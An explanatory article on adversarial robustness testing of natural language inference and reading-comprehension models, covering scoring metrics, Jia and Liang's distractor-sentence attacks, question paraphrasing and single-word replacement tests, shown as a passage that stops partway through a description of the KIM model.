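# Word and Sentence Edits That Break Natural Language Inference and Question Answering Models, and Their Influence on Robustness Testing

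## What do these attacks change, and when is a changed example a fair test?

Researchers use two tasks, natural language inference and extractive question answering, to measure how well a computer program understands written text. In each, the program (the "model") learns from many thousands of examples with known answers and is then tested on new ones. From 2017 on, researchers altered test examples by adding a sentence or swapping a word, looking for cases where the model answered wrongly but a person would still answer correctly. An example altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that makes it is called an attack. The idea came from image recognition and the terms from computer security, though most of this work is a form of testing.

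### The two tasks

An item in natural language inference (NLI) has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to choose one of three labels for the pair. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define the labels in plain terms. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Contradiction means that it must be false. Neutral covers everything else. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used to show paid online workers what to write. They gave one hypothesis for each label:

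- "There are animals outdoors." This is an entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral, since the premise mentions no stick and leaves the dogs' age open.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

Labeling two sentences a contradiction depends on the convention that both describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. Bowman and colleagues encouraged the same-event reading by having workers write every hypothesis as another caption for the same photo. An attacker who swaps one ocean for the other and anyone who later checks the result both rely on this convention to determine the new label.

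Their dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), holds 570,152 pairs with image captions as premises. Williams and colleagues followed it with MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports and telephone calls. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can test a model on kinds of text it never trained on. In both datasets, the label counted as correct for a test pair is the one chosen by a majority of five people. Of the pairs put to a vote, fewer than 60% got a unanimous label, and about 2% got no majority and are left out of standard scoring.

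In extractive question answering, or reading comprehension, a model receives a paragraph and a question and must answer by marking a run of words in the paragraph, with no list of options to choose from. The best-known dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016) with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One of its paragraphs describes precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity", so the right answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

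That freedom makes partly correct answers common, and Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore score each answer in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to a human answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for overlap. Suppose the human answer is "monsoon trough" and the model marks "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. For F1, drop "the", which leaves the model's answer with four words, two of them correct: precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Both words of the human answer appear in it, so recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 combines the two:

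$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

When a question has several human answers, the model gets its score against the closest one, and these scores are averaged over all questions. The monsoon phrases come from a real disagreement between human readers. People scored 86.8% F1 against each other on the SQuAD test set, so 100% is not the right standard for judging a model.

### Scoring a model under attack

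Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, define an adversary as a function. It takes a paragraph *p*, a question *q* and a correct answer *a*, optionally together with the model *f*, and returns an altered example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). The same notation fits NLI if *p* is the premise, *q* the hypothesis and *a* the label. Standard accuracy over a test set *D* is the average score *v*, where *v* is F1 for SQuAD and simply 1 or 0 for an NLI label:

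$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a),\, f\big)$$

Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the adversary *A* has altered each example:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\, f\big)$$

An adversary that can query the model may try several edits to an example and use the one that hurts the model's performance most. The model then gets credit for the example only if it answers every edited version correctly.

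Many later papers report attack success rate instead. The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library for running attacks on text, explains the measure in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds such systems). The library skips every item that the model already gets wrong, on the ground that there is nothing left to attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{items right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{items right before the attack}}$$

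Ten invented NLI items show how the figures relate.

| Items | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | right |
| 3 to 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right |

Standard accuracy is 8/10, or 80%. The attack success rate is 6/8, or 75%. Adversarial accuracy by Jia and Liang's formula is 3/10, or 30%, which includes item 10 because the model got it wrong at first but right after the edit. TextAttack skips items the model got wrong at the start, so its post-attack accuracy is 2/10, or 20%. The difference may be small on real test sets, but it is a reason to check the definitions before comparing figures across papers.

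The success rate can also mislead by itself. If a much weaker model starts with four right answers out of ten and loses three of them, the attack has the same 75% success rate, but the model's post-attack accuracy is 10%.

### Two conditions for a fair test

Under such a loose definition, an adversary could change "Two dogs are running through a field" to "No dogs are running through a field" and still label "There are animals outdoors" an entailment. A model that correctly answered "neutral" would be marked wrong. Jia and Liang therefore require the altered example to be valid, meaning that a person would judge *a′* to be the correct answer to *q′* given *p′*. They also require it to be close, in some sense, to the original. If it isn't close, the attacker has written a new and perhaps harder test, and we can learn little about the edit's effect from a lower score.

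For images, closeness brings validity along with it. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, write the attacker's problem as a search for an altered image *x′* that the model misclassifies while

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

so that the total change to the original image *x* stays under a cap *ε*. If the cap is so low that nobody can see the difference, a picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda, and no one needs to check the label again.

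The number of changed words in a text does not determine whether the old answer still holds. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made hypotheses by replacing one word or short phrase of the premise. Three of their pairs have edits of about the same small size but different labels. "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy". "A couple drinking wine" is neutral towards "A couple drinking champagne", since the wine could be red. "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", assuming both sentences describe the same event.

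An attacker also can't change a word as slightly as a pixel, which can become one shade darker. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "wine" to "champagne". Models convert each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers close to the lists for words used in similar contexts, and an attacker can adjust those numbers as freely as pixels. But *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that the result may not correspond to any word.

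Researchers have had to replace the cap on the size of a change with other constraints. TextAttack distinguishes attacks that keep the text looking similar, such as by adding a typo, from attacks that try to keep its meaning, usually by measuring similarity with another language-processing model. Jia and Liang instead left the original paragraph untouched and added a sentence to it. Such an example is valid as long as the added sentence does not contradict the correct answer. This is much easier than writing a faithful paraphrase, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning. All of these methods still need human readers to confirm the answers, and researchers disagree about how often published attacks pass that check.

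### What the model should do with the edit

In most attacks the correct answer is supposed to stay the same, but it need not. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, separate the two designs by the behavior each calls for. After a label-preserving edit, a robust model keeps its answer. After a label-changing edit, it must move to the new one. With the premise about the two dogs:

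- Label-preserving: "There are animals outdoors" becomes "There are animals outside". The pair was an entailment and still is.
- Label-changing: "There are animals outdoors" becomes "There are animals indoors". The entailment has turned into a contradiction.

A study can make both label-preserving and label-changing edits to the same items. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023), two annotators did this by hand with NLI hypotheses.

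A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when an edit preserves the meaning, and overstable if it fails to react when an edit changes the meaning.

- Oversensitivity: the model labels "There are animals outdoors" an entailment and "There are animals outside" neutral.
- Overstability: the model treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as though it stated that Tesla moved there in 1880.

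The sentences about Chicago come from Jia and Liang, who distinguished oversensitivity from overstability to set their attack apart from image attacks. Adding faint noise to a picture exposes oversensitivity, whereas their attack exposes overstability by adding a distractor, a sentence that resembles the question without answering it.

Whether an edit preserves the label does not determine whether it tests for oversensitivity or overstability. The distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it is a label-preserving edit, but a model misled by it is overstable because it fails to detect that the new sentence concerns another person and another year. Wang and colleagues therefore treat whether the label changes and whether the meaning changes as separate questions about an edit. Some test sets probe each failure separately. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset,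 uses paraphrased questions to test for oversensitivity and paragraphs with trap sentences to test for overstability.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. An attacker with black-box access can send in text and read the output. An attacker with white-box access can also use the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which indicate how the model's error would change if the input changed slightly.

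- Black-box: the attacker submits one rewording of a hypothesis after another and notes when the label flips.
- White-box: the attacker computes from the gradients which word most affects the error, and replaces that word.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines these terms somewhat more broadly. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes knowledge of the training data in white-box access and calls everything between white-box and black-box access gray-box. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

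Some black-box attacks never query the model, some read only its final answer, and some need the probability it assigns to every possible answer. Probabilities help because the attacker can see that an edit has made the current answer less likely, even before the answer changes. White-box attacks on text face a different problem, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and words are discrete, so no word swap can make a change that small. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes one remedy, which is to represent an edit as a direction in a space of numbers and use the gradient along that direction to estimate how much the edit would raise the error.

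### Four kinds of edit

Sorting attacks by what the attacker does is more useful for judging what an attack can show than sorting them by the size of the unit that changes. Surveys often sort by size, dividing attacks into those that change characters, words or sentences.

Some attacks insert a sentence. For example, "Wind causes leaves to fall" can be added to the paragraph on precipitation. It shares three words with the question, but the right answer is still "gravity". AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, generates distractors roughly like this one.

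Other attacks replace a word with one from a prepared list of synonyms, opposites or members of the same category, as in the work of Glockner and colleagues. The lists don't depend on any particular model, so every model is tested on the same altered examples and their scores are directly comparable. Replacement belongs to a larger family of edits that roughly preserve the text's structure, and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls that family the most studied in the field. One example in the paper changes a single number, from "100°F" to "102°F".

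A program can also search for the words. It tries many candidates against one model, keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer, and stops when the answer flips. Each model therefore gets its own altered examples, fitted to its weaknesses. This makes the test harsher, but it also leaves more room for invalid examples, because the program keeps any word that lowers confidence, and words that change the meaning often do.

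The last kind is a universal trigger, a fixed sequence of words that causes errors when added to many different inputs. The attacker searches for it once, usually with white-box access to a model, and can then put it in front of any hypothesis or into any paragraph without further computation. Because the sequence isn't tailored to each input, one that contains a word such as "not" will change the right answer for some of them.

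## How did one added sentence break reading-comprehension systems?

In 2017 the best system on SQuAD scored 84.7% F1, and people scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang doubted that machines read nearly as well as those scores suggest, and wanted to know whether the systems had learned much beyond matching keywords. One of their test paragraphs, about Super Bowl 50, mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A neural network named BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway" to the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Jia and Liang then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the added sentence is about a different game and gives his jersey number, not his age.

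### How AddSent writes a distractor

AddSent, the main attack in the paper, builds the added sentence out of the question itself. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it works like this:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question now reads "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
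2. The program chooses a fake answer. It sorts the right answer into one of 26 types, each of which has a fake answer fixed in advance. For people the fake answer is "Jeff Dean". In this case the software can tell only that the right answer is a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn questions into statements. The result here is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
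4. Five crowdworkers (paid online workers) each edit the statement into better English. Three others then throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer, which leaves at most five.

AddSent runs the model on every approved sentence and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This takes only a handful of queries and uses only the model's answers. The sentence goes at the end of the paragraph because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

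The first step must make the sentence irrelevant to the question but keep the wording similar. Picking the nearest word in GloVe probably also makes the change hard for a model to detect. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, point out that "America" and "Canada" have very similar embeddings. Swapping one for the other may therefore barely change the model's representation of the sentence, even though the sentence is now about a different country.

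### Three variants

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random instead of searching for the one that most hurts a model's performance. It therefore needs no access to any model, and every model gets the same altered paragraphs.

Neither AddSent nor AddOneSent alters every question. A question stays unchanged if the program finds no word to change or the crowdworkers approve no sentence. The *squad adversarial* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists 1,787 question-answer pairs for AddOneSent and 3,560 for AddSent. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions, so the counts would fit 1,000 originals plus altered copies of 787 of them, with about three approved sentences per altered question. If that is right, roughly a fifth of the questions behind every AddSent score had no distractor, and scores on the rest fell by more than the averages suggest.

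AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be a sentence. It searches for any ten words that confuse one particular model:

- The search starts from ten random words out of the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a standard sample of English.
- It visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question.
- It adds each resulting sequence to the paragraph, queries the model, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1.
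- It stops as soon as the model's top answer has no word in common with the right one. After three unsuccessful passes over the ten positions it also starts four fresh sequences, and after six passes it ends.

Expected F1 weights the score of every possible answer *â* by the probability that the model gives it, where *s* is the added text:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(\hat a, a)$$

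This figure changes a little with each word swap, whereas the F1 of the top answer stays the same through most swaps and then jumps. However, AddAny needs the model's probabilities and may need thousands of queries for one question. Jia and Liang illustrate AddAny with a five-word version and the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" The search began with "spring attention income getting reached" and ended with "tesla move move other george". The model answered "george" instead of "Prague".

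AddCommon runs the same search with only common words as candidates. Jia and Liang included it to test whether they could distract a model without repeating the question.

### The results

All scores come from 1,000 random questions in SQuAD's development set, since the test set is not public. Jia and Liang designed the attacks using single and ensemble versions of two neural networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines several trained copies of a model. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published systems, which they had not used during design, to check whether the attacks only exploited quirks of the first four.

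| Average F1 (%) | Four development models | All sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not run | not run |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not run | not run |

The AddOneSent averages are unweighted means of the scores Jia and Liang list for each model. They did not run AddAny on the twelve held-out systems because some don't expose their probabilities.

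Every system's score fell sharply under attack, and a higher score on ordinary paragraphs did not reliably mean a higher score on altered ones. An ensemble named SEDT fell from 80.1% to 35.0% under AddSent, while Dynamic Chunk Reader fell from 69.3% to 37.8%. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best, at about 46%. Jia and Liang guess that a component relating distant parts of the paragraph to one another helped these models gather all the evidence for the right answer.

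### Why people lost 13 points

People also did worse on AddSent, by 13.1 points, which might suggest that the distractors would confuse anyone. Most of that loss has a duller cause. Three crowdworkers answered each version of a question and the majority answer counted. AddSent then took the worst result among up to five versions. Suppose a group of readers slips on one paragraph in twenty, at random and regardless of what was added. Over five versions, the chance of at least one slip is

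$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

so a 5% error rate turns into 23% without any help from the distractors. Showing the same unaltered paragraph to five groups would have lowered the score in much the same way.

People lost only 3.4 points on AddOneSent, which gives them one version of each question, like an ordinary test. Their errors under AddSent also suggest that the added sentence did little to mislead them. Of the questions people answered correctly in the original but got wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3%.

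### Where the models went wrong

When one of the four main models answered exactly right on the original paragraph but failed under AddSent, it picked words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. *Power in Numbers* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a model trained without adversarial sentences, which scored 29.3% F1 on paragraphs with one distractor at the end. Asked what Rudyard Kipling was an influential spokesman for, it answered "oranges" instead of "imperialism", because the added sentence read "Robert Frost was an influential spokesman for oranges." In a manual review of 100 of its errors, 67 were of this kind, and another 29 were attributed to an added sentence that kept some of the question's nouns unchanged.

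BiDAF chooses the first and last words of its answer separately, so it sometimes began an answer in the original paragraph and ended it in the added sentence. In 5.0% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the answer had more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set.

These counts would mean little if the added sentences actually answered the questions. Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures on AddSent and found one such sentence, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors ("The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters"). They also read 100 failures on AddAny, which adds gibberish, and found no contradictions. The AddSent check is reassuring but small, and Jia and Liang did it themselves. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), however, mentions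 malformed distractors that answer the question among the errors one model still made after training on similar sentences.

In the same 100 AddSent failures, 75 of the added sentences had a changed name, 33 had the opposite of a word in the question and 17 had a changed number or date, with some having more than one of these. A few contained changes that the crowdworkers had introduced. For example, the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" was paired with the unhelpful sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

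Models were more likely to withstand the added sentence when the question shared an exact phrase with the original paragraph or was short. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble continued to get right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the paragraph, against 21.0% of those it began to get wrong. Similarly, 32.7% of the questions it continued to get right had eight words or fewer, against 11.8% of those it began to get wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word, which in a short question may be enough to make the added sentence look irrelevant. In a long question, most of the words stay the same, so the added sentence still closely resembles the question. We would expect both findings from a model that picks whichever part of the text looks most like the question.

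Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, found that some of the question's words matter far more than others. They estimated how much each word contributes to an answer by moving step by step from an empty question to the real one and adding up the gradients along the way. They applied this method to a newer model with 84.6% F1, using 1,000 AddSent cases that the model had answered correctly before the attack. The added sentences made the model answer wrongly in 508 of them. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model relied on heavily, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% in the remaining cases.

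They also made a few failed attacks work by restoring a word from the question. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" changed the model's answer. The model apparently relied on "Melfi" and gave too little weight to "Count".

### Examples that fool more than one model

AddSent chooses a sentence, and AddAny composes one, to target a single model. Jia and Liang checked whether those sentences also fooled the other three development systems.

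AddSent's examples mostly transferred from one model to another. Averaged over the four models, F1 was 31.3% on sentences chosen against the model itself and 36.1% on sentences chosen against one of the others. The second figure is still lower than the 43.4% for a random approved sentence, so a sentence that fools one model is more likely than average to fool another. AddAny's examples transferred much less well, with average F1 scores of 6.7% on a model's own examples and 51.0% on those made for the others. The exception was that examples made for the BiDAF ensemble lowered the closely related single BiDAF model's F1 to 25.0%.

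The likely reason is that AddAny examples depend more on the target model than AddSent examples do. An AddSent distractor comes from the question, a fixed list of fake answers and crowdworkers' edits. The target model only affects which of a few finished sentences is added, so a distractor that works probably exploits a weakness many models share. AddAny uses one model's probabilities to choose every word, so the final sequence may depend on details of that model's parameters that other models don't share.

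### Do these systems fail to understand language?

A model that switches its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean" almost certainly did not choose Elway by checking that the paragraph says what the question asks, because the same check would have ruled out Dean. Ordinary test paragraphs rarely expose this, because the closest match to the question is usually also the correct answer. The drop under AddSent therefore shows that many of the correct answers behind the 75% average did not depend on such a check. The drop occurred in twelve systems that were not used to design the attack, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one design.

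It is less clear whether the fault lies with the models or with the test they were trained for. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) traces the problem partly to SQuAD's guarantee that every question has an answer in its paragraph. A model only has to find the span that seems most related to the question. If few spans are plausible, this is much easier than verifying that the text supports the answer, as NLI requires. He concludes that SQuAD requires "only a very simplified version of question answering". On this view, a low AddSent score shows what the training data did not require, but not what the same network could learn from better data. However, BiDAF retrained on AddSent-style sentences still failed on a slightly different version of the attack.

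"Does not understand" also overstates the evidence. The model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied still answered correctly with about half of the distractors, and did so more often when the distractor lacked a word the model relied on. It used only part of the question. Keyword matching doesn't explain everything either. AddCommon lowered average F1 from 75.7% to 46.1% without deliberately reusing the question's words, and Jia and Liang don't explain why a string of common words does so much damage.

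Of the 39.0 points that the sixteen models lost under AddSent, a single random sentence accounts for 28.8. The other 10.2 come from trying several sentences and keeping the most harmful one. People lost a similar amount, 9.7 points, to that choice. A model normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same text, so random slips don't explain the models' extra loss. But any reader whose answers vary with the wording will score lower when only the worst answer counts. The losses from a single random sentence are therefore a better comparison, and the difference is still very large, at 28.8 points for models and 3.4 for people.

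The AddSent figure is more useful as a measure of security, meaning how often the model stays right when an opponent gets several attempts. AddAny allows thousands of attempts and access to the model's probabilities, which reduces accuracy to 6.7%. The 6.7% figure is a poor measure of comprehension, because no one tested people on the same word strings and the models had trained on ordinary prose.

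### Rewording the question instead

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, object that AddSent's sentences are unnatural and unlikely to appear in a real passage. This objection is important for estimating how often a system will fail in use, but less so for testing comprehension, since people who read the same odd paragraphs did almost as well as before. Gan and Ng instead left the paragraph unchanged and reworded the question without changing its meaning, which tests for oversensitivity.

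In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a paragraph states that New York has been America's largest city since the 1790s and that Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. If a question asks for the largest city in "the nineties of the 18th century" instead of "the 1790s", the answer is still New York, but a model may switch to "Philadelphia".

Gan and Ng made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. For the larger set, they trained a neural network to rewrite a question around a suggested word or phrase, took the suggestions from a paraphrase database, and discarded rewrites that a similarity model scored at 0.95 or below. Two crowdworkers then rated each of 3,000 rewritten questions. Gan and Ng kept a rewrite only if both workers agreed that it meant the same as the original, and they used at most one rewrite per original question, which left 1,062. The changes were slight, but when "What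 was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?" became "What was going on with subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?", one model's answer changed from "flattened" to "growth".

They wrote the other 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer of the right type. According to one paragraph, broadcasters have televised *Doctor Who* since 1963, and filming for HDTV began with a 2009 special. The original question was "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" The new one was "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" It takes "televised" and "since" from the sentence about 1963, and the model answered "1963".

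Gan and Ng tested BiDAF, DrQA (another reading-comprehension system), and BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text and then on SQuAD, where it outscored people.

| F1 (%) | 1,062 questions, original | Lightly reworded | 56 questions, original | Reworded towards a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 38.3 |

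Gan and Ng call the losses on the lightly reworded questions significant, but they are only 2 to 3 points, and there are no human scores for comparison. People might also lose a point or two. The losses on the handwritten questions are 26 to 43 points. Rewording by itself seems to have done modest harm, and most of the damage came from making the question's wording closer to the text around a wrong answer. AddSent exploits the same weakness, but here it appears with a natural question and an unchanged paragraph. AddSent also hurt BERT, which still scored more than 18 points below people in Jia's later tests.

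The handwritten set is small, though. BERT's exactly correct answers fell from 46 to 32 out of 56, a net loss of 14 questions. Gan and Ng also picked paragraphs that contained a suitable wrong answer, and they don't report having outside readers check the questions. The set shows that such failures are easy to find by hand, but not how often an ordinary user's phrasing would cause one. Later researchers have nonetheless used it alongside the larger set and both of Jia and Liang's sentence sets, as in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022).

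## How did replacing one word break natural language inference systems?

Distractor sentences are hard to use against NLI models because adding a statement to a premise or hypothesis can change how the two relate. Inspired by Jia and Liang's work, Glockner and colleagues instead changed a single word to test whether models trained on SNLI had learned simple facts about words, such as that something happening on Mars is not happening on Venus. Older NLI systems looked up such facts in resources like WordNet. The neural models that replaced them had only word embeddings and training examples, yet they scored higher on SNLI. Either they had learned the facts from the data, or SNLI rarely required them.

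### Building the test set

The premises come from SNLI's training set, so the models had trained on all of them. For each premise, a program generated several hypotheses, each with a different replacement word. A synonym or a hypernym (a word for a broader category, as "instrument" is for "saxophone") should produce an entailment. An antonym should produce a contradiction, and so should another member of the same category if the two exclude each other, as "five" and "seven" do. Glockner and colleagues did not aim to create neutral pairs, but the process produced a few.

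Most of the replacement words came from websites for people learning English, and they fall into 14 categories, including colors, countries, drinks and ordinal numbers. Every word occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model trained on SNLI can't fail merely because the word was missing from its training data. Some words are much rarer than others, though, with "Portugal" occurring in one example and "man" in 248,051.

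Automatic replacement produces some nonsense. If "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the result is "Michael Syria". The program checked each new word together with its neighbor against a list of word pairs from Wikipedia, and dropped the sentence if the pair occurred there fewer than ten times. Three crowdworkers then answered three yes-or-no questions about each remaining item:

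- Do the two sentences describe the same event? If not, the label is contradiction.
- Does the hypothesis add information to the premise? If it does, the label is neutral, and otherwise entailment.
- Is the hypothesis incorrect or ungrammatical? One "yes" was enough to discard the item.

The majority decided the label. This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would score 94.1% on them, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so the new pairs are easier for people.

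### Why a saxophone contradicts an electric guitar

A man holding a saxophone could also be holding an electric guitar. Older inference datasets did not assume that two sentences describe one event, so they would have labeled "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" neutral. Glockner and colleagues follow SNLI's convention, which does assume one event, and label the pair a contradiction. They add that a premise mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene, so a man holding both instruments would have had a different caption. Bowman and colleagues similarly reason that a worker who reads about a dog lying in the grass can assume it is the most prominent thing in the photo, and probably the only dog.

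The convention has odd consequences outside photo captions. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it would make a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because the two sentences can't describe the same event.

The workers also agreed less about contradictions than SNLI's workers did. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.61 for contradictions in the new set and 0.77 for those in SNLI's test set. Some of that gap may come from the measure, because kappa falls when nearly all items have the same label. Still, the models in this experiment trained on several hundred thousand pairs that followed the convention, so it is fair to judge them by it. It would be less fair to mark a model wrong for answering "neutral" about the guitar if it had learned inference from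 other data.

### The results

Glockner and colleagues tested three neural models. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence separately into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. Decomposable Attention matches each word of one sentence with similar words in the other, compares the matched words and adds up the results. ESIM also matches words, but first reads each sentence in order, so that a word's representation depends on its context. KIM adds information from WordNet to ESIM.

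| Accuracy (%) | SNLI test set | New test set | New test set, after adding MultiNLI to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | not run |
| WordNet rule | not run | 85.8 | not run |

The three models without WordNet lost between 22 and 33 points. Adding MultiNLI, which nearly doubles the training data, recovered 6 to 14 of them. Adding SciTail, a smaller dataset made from science exams, helped ESIM by 2 points and hurt the other two models.

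Models with similar total scores could differ widely on individual categories of words. ESIM got 96.1% of the color pairs right, but 25.4% of the countries, 21.0% of the ordinal numbers and 3.3% of the planets. In *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018) tested two more sentence encoders, InferSent and their own HBMP. The encoders' totals, 65.6% and 65.1%, were almost the same as ESIM's, but they scored 77.2% and 81.2% on countries, and 19 and 16 points below ESIM on the larger group of antonyms.

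### What the models knew about word pairs

Glockner and colleagues suspected that countries, nationalities and ordinals were hard because such words have similar embeddings. "Fifth" and "sixth" occur in much the same contexts, although they exclude each other. To check, the researchers grouped Decomposable Attention's results on contradictions by the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Accuracy fell at every step as similarity rose, from 46.2% for pairs between 0.5 and 0.6 to 20.2% for pairs above 0.9. Decomposable Attention is the model most exposed to this problem because it keeps its embeddings fixed during training and can't learn to move "fifth" away from "sixth".

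ESIM does adjust its embeddings. For this model, Glockner and colleagues counted how many training examples labeled contradiction had the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis.

| Contradiction examples in training with the same word pair | ESIM's accuracy on the new set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

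ESIM could evidently learn that two words exclude each other, often from a handful of examples, but it was bad at inferring this for pairs it had not seen. A person who knows that Peru and Mexico are different countries doesn't need an example with Peru in one sentence and Mexico in the other. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary, so no training set will contain more than a small share of them.

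The frequency figures are a correlation, and common pairs probably differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, "red" and "blue" each appear in many training examples without the other, which may give ESIM better representations of both words. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise from 40.2% to 98.5% comes from the paired examples.

### Giving a model a dictionary

KIM gives the network some of this knowledge directly. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) describes each pair of words with five numbers from WordNet. Three are 1 or 0, depending on whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category. The other two indicate whether one word names a broader or narrower category than the other, and they get smaller as the words get farther apart in WordNet's hierarchy. A hypernym (broader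 term) *n* steps up scores 1 − *n*/8, so "canid", one step above "dog", scores 0.875.

The five numbers enter ESIM at three stages. When the model matches words across the sentences, any pair with a WordNet relation gets a bonus. If *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the model's representations of a premise word and a hypothesis word, the matching score is

$$e_{ij} = a_i^{\mathsf T} b_j + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{the words are related in WordNet})$$

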